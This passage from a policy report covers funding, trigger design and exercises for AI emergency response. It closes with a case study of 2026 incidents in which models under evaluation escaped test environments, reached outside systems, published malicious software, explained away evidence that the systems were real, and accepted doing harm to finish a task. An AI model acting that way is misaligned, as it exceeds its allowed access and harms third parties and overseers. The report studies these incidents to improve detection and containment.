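|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues, which member states must pay | Slow, because governments have to agree on shares | High, unless a large payer leaves | Richer countries pay more | Free of company money, but large payers have influence |
| Voluntary pledges | Fast after a crisis | Low | Generous countries pay for the rest | Donors can attach conditions |
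| Levies on developers | Slow, because they need a law | High while the industry grows | Those who create the risk pay | Good if developers don't control the spending |
| Insurance | Moderate | Insurers can raise prices or withdraw | Riskier customers pay more, but poor ones may go without | Insurers answer to shareholders |
| Philanthropy | Very fast | Depends on a few donors | Donors pay by choice, and the public has no say | Depends on where the donor's wealth comes from |

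Philanthropy is the fastest source of funding. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after its first conversation with the founder, and few governments could move that quickly. Coefficient Giving's main constraint now is staff time rather than money. But it can change its priorities at any time, so a country can't rely on it to fund a service that is needed continuously.

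Dues are steadier, but they can still fall when a large member leaves. The United States was responsible for more than a fifth of the WHO's dues when it announced in January 2025 that it would leave. Partly as a result, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. A new AI body would be even more exposed to such a loss if it relied on dues from the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

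Insurance mainly pays for losses, so it won't fund a warning desk by itself. An insurer can still improve preparedness by refusing to cover a hospital that keeps no offline backups, or by charging it more. This works best for moderate losses that happen often enough to price. Insurers are likely to exclude or limit their cover for the worst catastrophes, because one event could bring claims from all their customers at once.

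The most practical way to fund a small international service is probably to start with a grant covering three to five years and to have governments agree at the outset on how dues or a levy will replace it. Without that agreement, the service may close when the donor loses interest.

### Should AI developers pay?

The argument for making developers pay is that they earn money from systems whose failures mostly hurt other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage, but only $5 million of that damage would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, even though society would gain a net $40 million. Without a levy, taxpayers in countries like C pay for the response to a product that may have earned them nothing.

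A flat levy would raise money but wouldn't affect whether a developer adopts a safeguard, since the developer would owe the same amount either way. To influence that decision, the rate would have to be lower for developers that take more care, and a regulator would need a reliable way to measure care.

Governments also have to choose what to charge for. A levy on revenue is simple. If the developers it covers together earn $50 billion a year, a rate of 0.01% raises $5 million. But it doesn't cover a developer that gives away a powerful open-weight model. A levy on the computing power used in training would cover that developer, but it would also charge for models that turn out to be harmless.

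C also can't tax a company in A that has no office in C. An international compensation scheme for oil spills suggests a way round this. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into a fund for the victims of tanker spills, so a member country can collect from importers in its own ports without pursuing the shipowner. C could similarly charge large businesses that buy AI services, though some of them would pass the cost on to customers who had nothing to do with the risk.

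Voluntary funding carries conflicts of interest, which strengthens the case for a compulsory levy. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends heavily on the value of OpenAI, so a grantee whose research showed that governments should halt the sale of an OpenAI model would threaten its own funder's income. The Foundation also announced its plans when, as Fortune (2026) noted, lawsuits were alleging that AI chatbots had made mental health crises worse. The cybersecurity pledge came less than two months after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Even if the motives are entirely good, hospitals that build their defences around one company's discounted tools may find it hard to stop using them, or to criticise the company when its model is involved in an attack.

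The AI Safety Fund used to be more independent of its donors. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it until June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by the four companies that pay into the fund, then took over.

A conflict of interest isn't proof of bias. The fund's December 2025 grants include one to Apollo Research for monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users, and one for tests of whether agents could carry out tasks that lead to large-scale harm. A company that wanted to avoid awkward findings would be unlikely to fund this work. The greater danger is that researchers avoid subjects they think a donor would dislike, which a list of successful grants can't show.

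Making the payment compulsory reduces this problem but does not remove it. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their own products since 1992. The fees let the regulator hire more reviewers and work faster, but officials renegotiate the programme with the industry every five years, and critics say this gives companies too much influence over the regulator's priorities. An AI levy would be less open to such influence if parliament set the rate for a long period, the money went to a body with no developers on its board, and that body could publish its findings without the companies' approval.

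Developers should pay separately for their own preparations, such as a security team that answers calls at night. This spending is a cost of selling their products, and they shouldn't be able to present it as a donation.

### What a small notification desk would cost

The following illustrative costing is for an international desk that takes calls about AI incidents at any hour and passes warnings to the right governments. On each shift, one person answers calls, one judges the technical evidence and one contacts other countries.

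The 4.2 people it takes to fill one post around the clock also need holidays, sick leave and training. If these take up eight weeks a year, each person is available for 44 weeks out of 52, and the post needs:

4.2 × 52 ÷ 44 ≈ 5 people

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Staff for one post | 4.2, plus cover for absences | 5 people |
| Staff for three posts | 3 × 5 | 15 people |
| Yearly staff cost | 15 × $150,000 | $2.25 million |

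The $150,000 is the full cost of employing someone, including pension and taxes. Equipment, secure communications, translation, office space and exercises would cost extra. The desk may also have to pay more for people who understand frontier models, since AI companies want to hire them too. At $250,000 each, the staff would cost $3.75 million.

Thirty countries could cover the lower figure by paying $75,000 each a year. A donor could instead endow the desk, which would take about $56 million at a yearly payout of 4%. That is less than the $68 million in three-year funding that Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. One per cent of the proposed Global Fund for AI would pay the staff for 13 years.

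The desk itself is cheap, but a warning sent at night is useless if nobody in the receiving country answers. If 100 countries each hired five people at an average of $50,000 a year to keep one post staffed around the clock, they would spend $25 million a year in total, or 11 times as much as the desk. Many countries already have a cyber team or civil protection office that is staffed overnight, and training those staff to handle a call about AI would cost much less.

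## Choosing what to fund and when to release it

A funder with a few million dollars can pay for only a handful of the measures in a catalogue. It has to choose which to fund now and how much money to hold back for an emergency.

### From a catalogue to a portfolio

It makes sense for funders to start by ruling out work that someone else will pay for. Zaremba points out that many large companies can spend heavily on their own cyber defences, so the OpenAI Foundation expects to concentrate on organisations that can't. A small funder should therefore ask the Foundation about its plans before buying security tools for hospitals.

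For the measures that remain, the funder should estimate what the next dollar would add, which can be very different from what the whole programme is worth. A network that hospitals use to warn one another may be very valuable, but if 95 of a country's 100 hospitals have already joined, another grant can add only five more.

The timing of a grant can matter as much as its value. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth over $1 million in total. Two, totalling $700,000, went to FAR.AI and Apart Research for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needed such tests before its enforcement powers began on 2 August, so the same grants would have been worth less in September. Another $100,000 paid for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, on the argument that defending them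 now costs far less than rebuilding them later. This argument is plausible but hard to check, because nobody will know whether the institutions would have survived without the grant.

The funder should also spread its money across prevention, response and recovery, so that one failure doesn't defeat everything it has paid for. The shares needn't be equal.

Finally, before making a grant, a funder should decide what would end it. It might stop funding a night desk if a government takes over the cost, the desk misses two test calls in a year, or most attackers switch to models that the desk can't help shut off. Without such conditions, funders tend to renew grants because stopping is unpleasant.

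### Three projects and $6 million

In this invented example, a funder has $6 million and three possible projects that cost $3 million each. It expects that, over the life of the grants, attacks on hospitals will cause $50 million of losses and stolen or self-copying models will cause $40 million.

Patching hospital software would prevent 60% of hospital losses, and better backups would halve whatever losses remain. A desk that gets cloud companies to isolate rented machines quickly would prevent 30% of the losses from stolen and self-copying models.

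| Project | Benefit on its own | Benefit per dollar | Benefit once patching is funded | Scenarios it helps with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Patching | $30 million | 10 | | Hospital attack |
| Backups | $25 million | 8.3 | $10 million | Hospital attack |
| Cloud desk | $12 million | 4 | $12 million | Stolen model; self-copying model |

The two hospital projects, patching and backups, offer the most benefit per dollar, but funding both leaves the funder with nothing for two of the three scenarios. If the funder instead chooses projects by how many gaps they close, it will fund the cloud desk and one hospital project, and patching is the better hospital project.

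Most of this difference comes from a mistake in the first ranking, which counts some hospital losses twice. After patching, only $20 million of hospital losses remain, so backups save $10 million, not $25 million. The desk still saves $12 million. Patching and the desk together save $42 million, compared with $40 million for patching and backups, so the corrected calculation agrees with the gap count.

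Corrected benefit and the gap count won't always agree. The desk is better than backups only if losses from stolen and self-copying models exceed about $33 million, because 30% of those losses must be more than $10 million. If the losses are $20 million, backups are better, but the desk would still score higher on the unweighted gap count. A funder could reasonably choose by corrected benefit, then use the gap count to check whether it has left a terrible scenario without any response.

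### Another layer of defence, or more prevention?

Founders Pledge argues that funders should put more money into limiting the damage after prevention fails. It describes three layers of defence. Prevention makes it less likely that anyone deploys a dangerous AI system, response keeps a local catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from destroying humanity's long-term future.

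The argument is easiest to see as a multiplication. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a local catastrophe, a 20% chance that it then becomes global, and a 50% chance that a global catastrophe becomes existential:

10% × 20% × 50% = 1%

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result. The next dollar should therefore go toward whichever number it can cut by the largest proportion, which may well be one that few people have worked on.

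Founders Pledge gives three further reasons to fund resilience. It helps against many threats at once, including pandemics and nuclear war. Philanthropists have neglected it. It may also be easier than prevention, because companies and countries racing to deploy AI make prevention harder, and crisis managers already have methods to build on. Founders Pledge's suggestions include developing better ways to disconnect a system, training key people to resist bribery and blackmail by an AI, and offering even a misaligned AI some resources so that it has less to gain from taking over.

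Prevention has a benefit that the multiplication leaves out, because halving the first number also halves the chance of a local catastrophe, which could itself kill thousands of people. Those deaths would not be prevented by halving the last number. The layers may also fail together, since a system capable enough to escape its developer's controls may also be able to evade the team sent to shut it down. Alignment research tries to remove the danger at its source, and developers can apply a successful method to every later model.

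Prevention can also quickly produce results that an emergency team could not. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

Supporters of resilience can reply that Google chose to cooperate and the next developer may not. Alignment also does little to stop the hospital attack if the criminals remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, because the model then does what its users want. Early failures will probably involve systems far less capable than one that could outwit every defender, so a response team could still help.

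Founders Pledge's claim that resilience is easier seems the weakest part of its case. Bargaining with a misaligned AI requires at least as much technical understanding as alignment does, and a ban on AI in nuclear command would face the same competitive pressure as a ban on deployment. Its claim that resilience is neglected is stronger, though the OpenAI Foundation's new resilience grants have weakened it.

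Founders Pledge calls both alignment research and governance crucial, and it doesn't ask donors to choose only one layer. Its *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* lists recommended organisations in four areas, including technical safety. Three of the five grants Founders Pledge made in early 2026 funded model evaluations. The grant closest to emergency response was $301,600 for Future Matters, which helps about 130 organisations coordinate when an incident occurs.

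A small funder can probably do more good by funding response than alignment, because the first few million dollars spent on response could create services that don't yet exist, while alignment already receives far more money. That advantage would shrink once the basic posts were filled, so it isn't a reason for governments to move most of their safety budgets out of prevention.

### Matching the instrument to the job

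| Instrument | How it works | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Anyone may apply by a deadline | Research, when the funder doesn't know who has the best idea | Slow, with gaps between rounds |
| Directed grant | The funder picks the recipient | An urgent job that few organisations can do | Favours people the funder already knows |
| Prize | The funder pays whoever solves a problem | A result that is easy to check, such as finding hidden copies of a model in a test network | Entrants pay their own costs first |
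| Advance purchase commitment | A buyer promises to buy a product before it is ready | Something with no market until an emergency | The product may fail |
| Standing retainer | Experts receive a yearly fee and must come when called | Scarce skills needed within hours | Several clients may call at once |
| Emergency reserve | An official can release cash at any time | Emergencies that nobody described in advance | Idle money is tempting to cut |
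| Contingent finance | A contract releases money when a trigger is met | Large losses that outsiders can measure quickly | It may pay late or not at all |

Health funders combine several of these. During an Ebola outbreak in May 2026, Gavi (2026), the international vaccine alliance, made up to $50 million available, the most its chief executive can approve alone. Up to $40 million of that was for speeding up vaccine access, so that manufacturers could start production as soon as a candidate was ready. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *High-Level Summary of Recommendations and Enabling Actions* (2025) proposes a standby list of manufacturers for each region.

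Retainers look especially useful for AI emergencies. Country C's health ministry has five of the eight specialist teams it needs to restore its hospitals' records in time, and it could pay a private firm a retainer to keep three more available. But if countries D and E have retainers with the same firm, all three countries may be counting on the same people. The contract should specify how many other clients can call them out at the same time.

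### The pandemic insurance that paid late

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016, after money arrived too slowly in the West African Ebola crisis. It had two parts, or "windows". A steering body could release donors' money from the cash window at its discretion. The insurance window, which opened in July 2017, could pay up to $425 million if an outbreak met fixed conditions. Investors put up $320 million of this by buying bonds. They earned a return but would lose some or all of their money if the conditions were met.

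The first test was an Ebola outbreak that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. For a payout, the disease had to cause more than 250 confirmed deaths and affect more than one country, according to Artemis, which covers the market for such bonds. Artemis reported that there had been no payout when the toll was 296. The toll later reached 2,169, and the insurance still paid nothing, reportedly because too few people had died in any other country (GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*). The cash window did provide $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for this one in 2019.

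Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan point out in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (2025) that the insurance was meant for epidemics in several countries, and that only four people had died outside the Congo, all in Uganda. They think critics should have objected to the choice of event to insure, not to the trigger. They are right about the contract, but the insurance did little to help the Congo.

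For Covid-19, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries served by the Bank's two main lending arms
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- exponential growth in cases in the countries the Bank serves

Together with the trustee's record, the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, the fact sheet shows how long the money took:

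| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 January | The WHO declared an international emergency |
| 31 March | Cases first met the growth condition |
| 16 April | An independent firm determined that all the conditions had been met |
| 24 April | $63.34 million arrived from reinsurers |
| 27 April | The steering body divided the money among 64 countries |
| 15 May | $132.51 million arrived from the bonds |
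| 30 September | The last of the money had been transferred |

The conditions were met 77 days after the WHO's declaration, and the last transfers came eight months after it. Madhav and colleagues put the first delay at about five weeks because they count from 11 March, when the WHO first called Covid-19 a pandemic.

In *The future of pandemic financing*, Meenan (2020) blames much of the delay on the growth condition, which used 12 weeks of case data and took another two weeks to calculate. In the Bank's defence, the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the insurance was triggered. But Meenan notes that those 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, so there had been clear signs of a severe crisis much earlier.

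The payout was also limited by design. Covid-19 triggered all $150 million of one class of cover but only 16.67% of the other, which was worth $275 million:

$150 million + (16.67% × $275 million) ≈ $195.84 million

That works out at about $3 million per country.

Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, or about 25 cents for each dollar of maximum cover over three years. At that price, insurance that pays either in full or not at all is a better buy than holding cash only if the chance of a payout is above 25%. The insurance paid out more than it cost, but Covid-19 met the conditions for a payout just three months before the cover expired.

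Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake" (Devex's *World Bank pandemic facility 'an embarrassing mistake,' says former chief economist*). The Devex opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued that the Bank should improve the experiment rather than discard it. The Bank did not renew the insurance. In August 2025, Madhav and colleagues were still calling for a proper independent evaluation.

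### An official instead of a formula

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) mostly leaves the decision to one person, the Emergency Relief Coordinator. Under the CERF (2025) handbook, the coordinator can allocate money on incomplete information and, in very urgent cases, without waiting for a request. The coordinator can add more money if better information shows that the emergency is worse than it looked. Approval can take as little as 48 hours, according to the Food Security Cluster's *Central Emergency Response Fund*.

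CERF also lets agencies start before its money reaches them. They can normally backdate a project's start to up to six weeks before approval, but not to before the emergency began. They spend their own reserves, or hand out supplies they already have, and CERF repays them.

The WHO declared the 2026 Ebola outbreak an international emergency on 17 May. Five days later, Reuters' *UN sends emergency funds and staff to tackle Congo Ebola crisis* (2026) reported that the UN was releasing around $60 million from its Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). CERF also paid for South Sudan to prepare for imported cases (Radio Tamazuj's *UN releases $8 million for Ebola readiness in South Sudan, Burundi* (2026)). The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) could not have paid for those preparations, because its rules excluded neighbouring countries with no cases of their own.

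But CERF depends on voluntary donations, covers only part of the cost of a response, and typically doesn't help countries that have enough capacity to respond themselves. It mainly funds UN agencies, so a hospital or cloud company can't simply apply. Because its funding is discretionary, countries also can't easily know in advance whether they will get help.

CERF uses automatic triggers for some hazards that people can forecast, such as drought. Once a trigger is reached, CERF quickly pays for projects it has already approved. This works when the forecast is good, but nobody can yet forecast an AI emergency that well.

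A committee can be slower than either method. Under the Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), the board meets within three weeks of a WHO declaration. If it agrees to act, the teams running existing projects are briefed within a week and then have two weeks to request changes. A decision on major changes should take no more than another two weeks. The whole process could take up to eight weeks, although the board can move faster.

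### A trigger for an AI emergency fund

Madhav and colleagues want triggers to be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. An AI fund would struggle to meet that standard if it paid only when AI had caused the harm. At hour 2 of the hospital attack, C's officials know that several hospitals have lost their records, but not why. If the fund waits for investigators to establish what role AI played, the specialists may arrive too late.

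The first payment should therefore depend on effects that responders can confirm within an hour. Such a trigger would also have released money in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed millions of computers, although no AI attack was involved. That seems acceptable, because hospitals need help whatever the cause. This is also a good reason to cover AI emergencies through a broader fund for cyber and technology emergencies.

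Insurance is a poor source for this first payment. Policies often exclude war and terrorism, so an insurer could refuse to pay until somebody had ruled out that a foreign state was responsible. The contract would also need to specify whether attacks by the same agent on 30 hospitals counted as one event or 30. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and the insured went to court over whether the two plane strikes on the World Trade Center were one event or two.

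Some AI emergencies have no visible effects at first, such as a model running on rented machines outside its developer's control. In that case, money could be released once either the developer or the cloud company confirmed what was happening. Requiring both to confirm it would let a developer worried about its reputation delay the money.

Even an immediate decision may not put money in a bank account within hours. In the hospital attack, the agent reaches a second country at hour 20, quite possibly before a transfer would clear. So the fund should begin by guaranteeing the specialists' fees, under retainers it has already signed, and settle the bills later. One possible design, with invented sums, would release money in three stages:

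| Release | Condition | Who decides | Limit per country |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Within an hour | Two unconnected organisations report the same failure of an essential service, or a developer or cloud company confirms an uncontrolled model | A duty officer checks that the reports are genuine and has no further discretion | $200,000 in specialists' time |
| Within six hours | The harm is spreading, or the country lacks the people to contain it | One official, or a deputy | $3 million |
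| After a week | Needs remain that nobody else will cover | A board | Set case by case |

The small first release makes false alarms affordable. Fifteen a year would cost $3 million, compared with $45 million if the fund automatically released the larger sum each time. Providing specialists instead of cash gives a ministry less reason to describe an ordinary fault as an attack. The official who approves the second release shouldn't work for an organisation that would receive the money.

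Countries that use the same vulnerable software should qualify for funding before the attack reaches them, because patching costs least then. But this could quickly exhaust the fund. If 60 countries each needed $3 million, they would need $180 million in total, and a $30 million fund could give each only $500,000. Donors should decide beforehand whether to divide the money equally or send most of it to the countries where it could still stop the attack.

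## Testing whether preparations work

Country B has promised to isolate attacking machines within two hours of a request, and the emergency fund has promised specialists within one hour. Nobody yet knows whether either can keep its promise. There are three ways to find out: read the documents, run an exercise, or study what people did in a real incident.

Reading documents is cheap, and one team can cover dozens of countries. It's a good way to find gaps, but it doesn't show whether anyone will answer the phone number listed in a plan. An exercise can show that. It's less good at showing how people behave under real pressure, because everyone taking part knows that no patient will die if they get it wrong. A real incident shows how people behave under pressure, but only in the emergency that happened, and often the only account comes from the organisation that made the mistake.

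Reviewers can learn more by visiting the firms they assess. Sweden's financial supervisor checked 50 firms against the EU's DORA rules and reported in May 2026 that many fell short, with weaknesses in their crisis and recovery plans. In September it began a closer review of how firms protect themselves against AI-aided attacks, this time with visits (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*).

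### What 24 countries have on paper

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. The answers place each country in one of five tiers for each indicator, ranked from highest to lowest as S, A, B, C and D. Qiao and colleagues describe arrangements in tiers S and A as "relatively stable".

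| Indicator | Share of countries in tier S or A | What a country needs for tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds | A body responsible for monitoring AI risks, an official risk report, and either regular updates or public warnings |
| Emergency response | About 40% | A plan that covers AI; coordination between agencies, a review after an incident or a record of recovery; and one exercise or real response since 2024 |
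| Incident reporting | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a record of handling a specific incident |
| Cross-border notification and exercises | Under 30% | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus an information-sharing agreement or a joint warning |

Many more countries can monitor for problems than can respond to them. Only about six have stable arrangements for incident reporting, so at most about six can have stable arrangements in all four areas.

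The criteria for emergency response assess whether arrangements exist, not how well they work. A country can reach tier A with a plan, a rule on coordination and a single exercise. The outcome of the exercise doesn't affect the tier, so a country whose ministers couldn't agree on who was in charge is rated the same as one that quickly stopped the simulated attack. Tier S, the top tier, requires a response to a real incident and a review afterwards, but no exercise. A country that has had no AI incidents therefore can't reach it, however well it has practised.

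The incident reporting indicator has a similar problem. Its full name includes the sharing of near misses, but a country can reach even tier S without requiring anyone to report them. Some countries that score well might therefore never learn that a model nearly caused a disaster.

The study could also make countries look less prepared than they are. It doesn't count general cybersecurity rules unless they mention AI, so a country could score badly even if its cyber team would handle the hospital attack well under an ordinary plan. A country that keeps its plans secret could also score badly.

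The percentages also do not represent the world as a whole. Qiao and colleagues chose the countries partly because they publish enough to assess. Thirteen are high-income countries, and only three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are in the lower-middle- and low-income group. The results are most useful as a list of questions to ask each government, starting with why it has no reporting channel or cross-border exercise on record.

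### What officials found when they practised

Most published AI emergency exercises have been tabletop exercises, in which people play officials, receive a story in instalments and discuss what they would do. These exercises are good at exposing confusion about roles and powers, but they can't show whether a cloud company would receive an order and carry it out.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila developed them together. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a national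 champion. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over the attackers' supplier.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Their agencies had never assessed how exposed essential services were to AI-aided attacks, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. They had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. The officials found that giving specific advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than issuing a broad public warning or saying nothing.

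A government could fix most of these failures before the next emergency, which is a good reason to hold such exercises. It's less clear how much weight to give the agreement between the three countries, because they all played the same scenario. That scenario involved a state-backed developer, so arguments about such developers were bound to come up.

Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's American "Robot Insurgency" exercises wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series of ten exercises on biology, with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design, a pandemic follows, and several states and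 other groups race to get similar weapons.

The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. But their recommendations depended heavily on how they judged the threat, including whether they thought AI only helps people who could already make biological weapons or changes the danger altogether. The exercise is therefore useful for finding out where experts disagree. It is weaker evidence about which capabilities are needed, because participants named what they thought was missing and nobody tested whether it would have helped.

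The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an April 2025 exercise that deliberately gave people playing US departments and agencies ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. They then received signs of foreign interference, followed by hints that China might have built human-level AI. The ambiguity is realistic and worth copying, since officials faced the same kind of doubt in the case of the model on rented machines.

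### What changed afterwards

An exercise is much more useful if someone fixes what went wrong and then tests the fix. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies, federal agencies and foreign participants in 2024. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the lessons were to go into a playbook for working together on such incidents. CISA published the playbook in January 2025, but it would take another exercise to show whether people can use it.

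On 18 May 2026, the G7's finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities simulated a large cyberattack on all seven members at once. According to the U.S. Treasury (2026), they tested improvements from earlier simulations and workshops, and adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often. The Treasury called the exercise a success, but its announcement lists no failures and doesn't mention AI in the scenario.

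In October the G7's finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on attacks that use the most advanced AI models. Colliander, citing Reuters, reports that officials will use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals, and that private banks may join in. Officials had not announced a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

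AI companies are also practising, though not always for the emergency itself. Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been quietly rehearsing for a possible backlash from the public and Washington after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), relaying an Axios report. These rehearsals would help a company survive a disaster politically, but they wouldn't help repair the damage, such as by restoring hospital records. The companies may also hold private drills on containment, which outsiders can't judge.

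Exercises for other emergencies are more developed than those for AI. Qiao and colleagues suggest learning from Polaris II, an exercise the World Health Organization ran in April 2026 to test how well countries could share information, mobilise staff and coordinate during a disease outbreak.

### Putting a clock on it

The published lessons from these AI exercises mostly describe problems. Planners also need measurements to tell whether the next exercise went better.

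Time is the most obvious thing to measure. In this invented example, countries B and C rehearse the hospital attack twice. Between the exercises, C gets a direct phone number for B's duty officer, and B lets that officer sign an isolation order without waiting for a minister.

| Stage | When the stage ends | First exercise (hours) | Second exercise (hours) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Detect | C's cyber team recognises an attack | 2 | 2 |
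| Trace | The team finds the machines in B | 8 | 8 |
| Notify | B's duty officer verifies C's request | 3 | 0.5 |
| Decide | B signs the order | 6 | 1 |
| Contain | The cloud company cuts the machines off and somebody checks | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 21 | 12 |

The first attempt fails because the agent reaches a second country's hospitals at hour 20. B also takes eight hours to act on a verified request, though it promised to act within two. In the second attempt, B takes an hour and a half, and the whole response finishes with eight hours to spare. This improvement required no new technology. As the table shows, tracing the machines now takes two-thirds of the total time, so that is the step to examine next.

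A test has to time the response from the start of the attack. If timing starts when somebody notices the attack, a team that takes a month to notice looks as good as one that takes a minute. Timing should stop only when somebody has confirmed that the machines are off, because signing an order doesn't turn them off.

Observers should measure more than speed, because a team could score well on speed alone by shutting down everything at the first sign of trouble. They should also count the innocent customers who lose service and the wrong decisions that officials make. Some exercises should include a false alarm, where the best response is to investigate and leave the machines running.

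A live drill tests the notification and containment stages better than a discussion does. C's officer can call B's at night without warning, and the cloud company can isolate a dummy account. Somebody outside the response team should write the scenario and record the times, since people tend to judge their own work leniently.

Even then, a few good results prove less than they seem to. Suppose a team passes five drills out of five. If its true chance of success were only 55%, it would still manage this about one time in 20:

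0.55^5 ≈ 5%

Five passes are encouraging, but they don't show that the team will succeed nine times out of ten. Frequent small drills, such as a monthly test call, provide more evidence with little effort.

### The breakouts of 2026

AI companies had some unplanned tests of their preparations in 2026, when models that they or their partners were evaluating got into real outside systems. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* names Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as companies involved. These cases caused limited damage compared with the emergencies in this report's examples, but they show how quickly organisations noticed a problem, stopped it and told the people affected.

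Anthropic gave detailed dates in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and described its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI described its pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents take place; nobody notices |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face |
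| 23 July | Anthropic starts checking its own records and halts all its cyber tests the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the three organisations affected |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports a separate incident, in its own testing of an Anthropic model |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes new monitoring and rules for outside testers |
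| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident and an agreement for an independent investigation |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |

Anthropic moved fairly fast once it began its review. It halted the tests on the first day, before it had confirmed any cases, and told the affected organisations four days later, after a weekend. That delay would be far too long in the hospital attack.

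Detection was much worse. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic took at least 85 days to identify them. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything either, and on 30 July it was still trying to contact the third. A plan that relies on victims to report incidents would have failed in these cases.

Outside defences acted faster in one case. A model published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The site's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, months before a person at Anthropic knew what had happened. Automatic checks can be very valuable when they limit the damage before anyone understands the incident.

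Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed its own breakout two days earlier. Without that disclosure, the April incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. This is perhaps the best evidence so far for companies sharing information about incidents, which is one of the weakest areas in the 24-country study.

#### How good was the search?

Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs and caught three of the four incidents now known. The company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Four cases are too few to reliably estimate what share of incidents the first search caught, and nobody can count incidents that both searches missed. Still, it would have been a mistake to treat the first search as proof that the problem was over.

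The company's explanation changed too. On 30 July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because a misconfigured test environment had left its models with internet access that they had been told they didn't have. A month later it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. Models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Companies should treat a review written in the first week as a draft. If Anthropic had stopped at its first explanation, it might have fixed the test environment without addressing the models' behaviour.

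#### What the companies changed

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards. It has since added an automatic monitor that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards must now check before each test that the environment is sealed, state what the model may access, and watch the test live.

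These sensible changes address the slowest part of the response, but an alarm helps only if people believe it. Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which let the tasks stay in use for too long. Testing the new monitor properly would require planting harmless violations and recording how many it catches and what staff do next.

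Sealed environments aren't enough, because some tests need a live connection. In the British incident, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions. Tests like this depend much more on clear limits and on someone being able to stop the model quickly.

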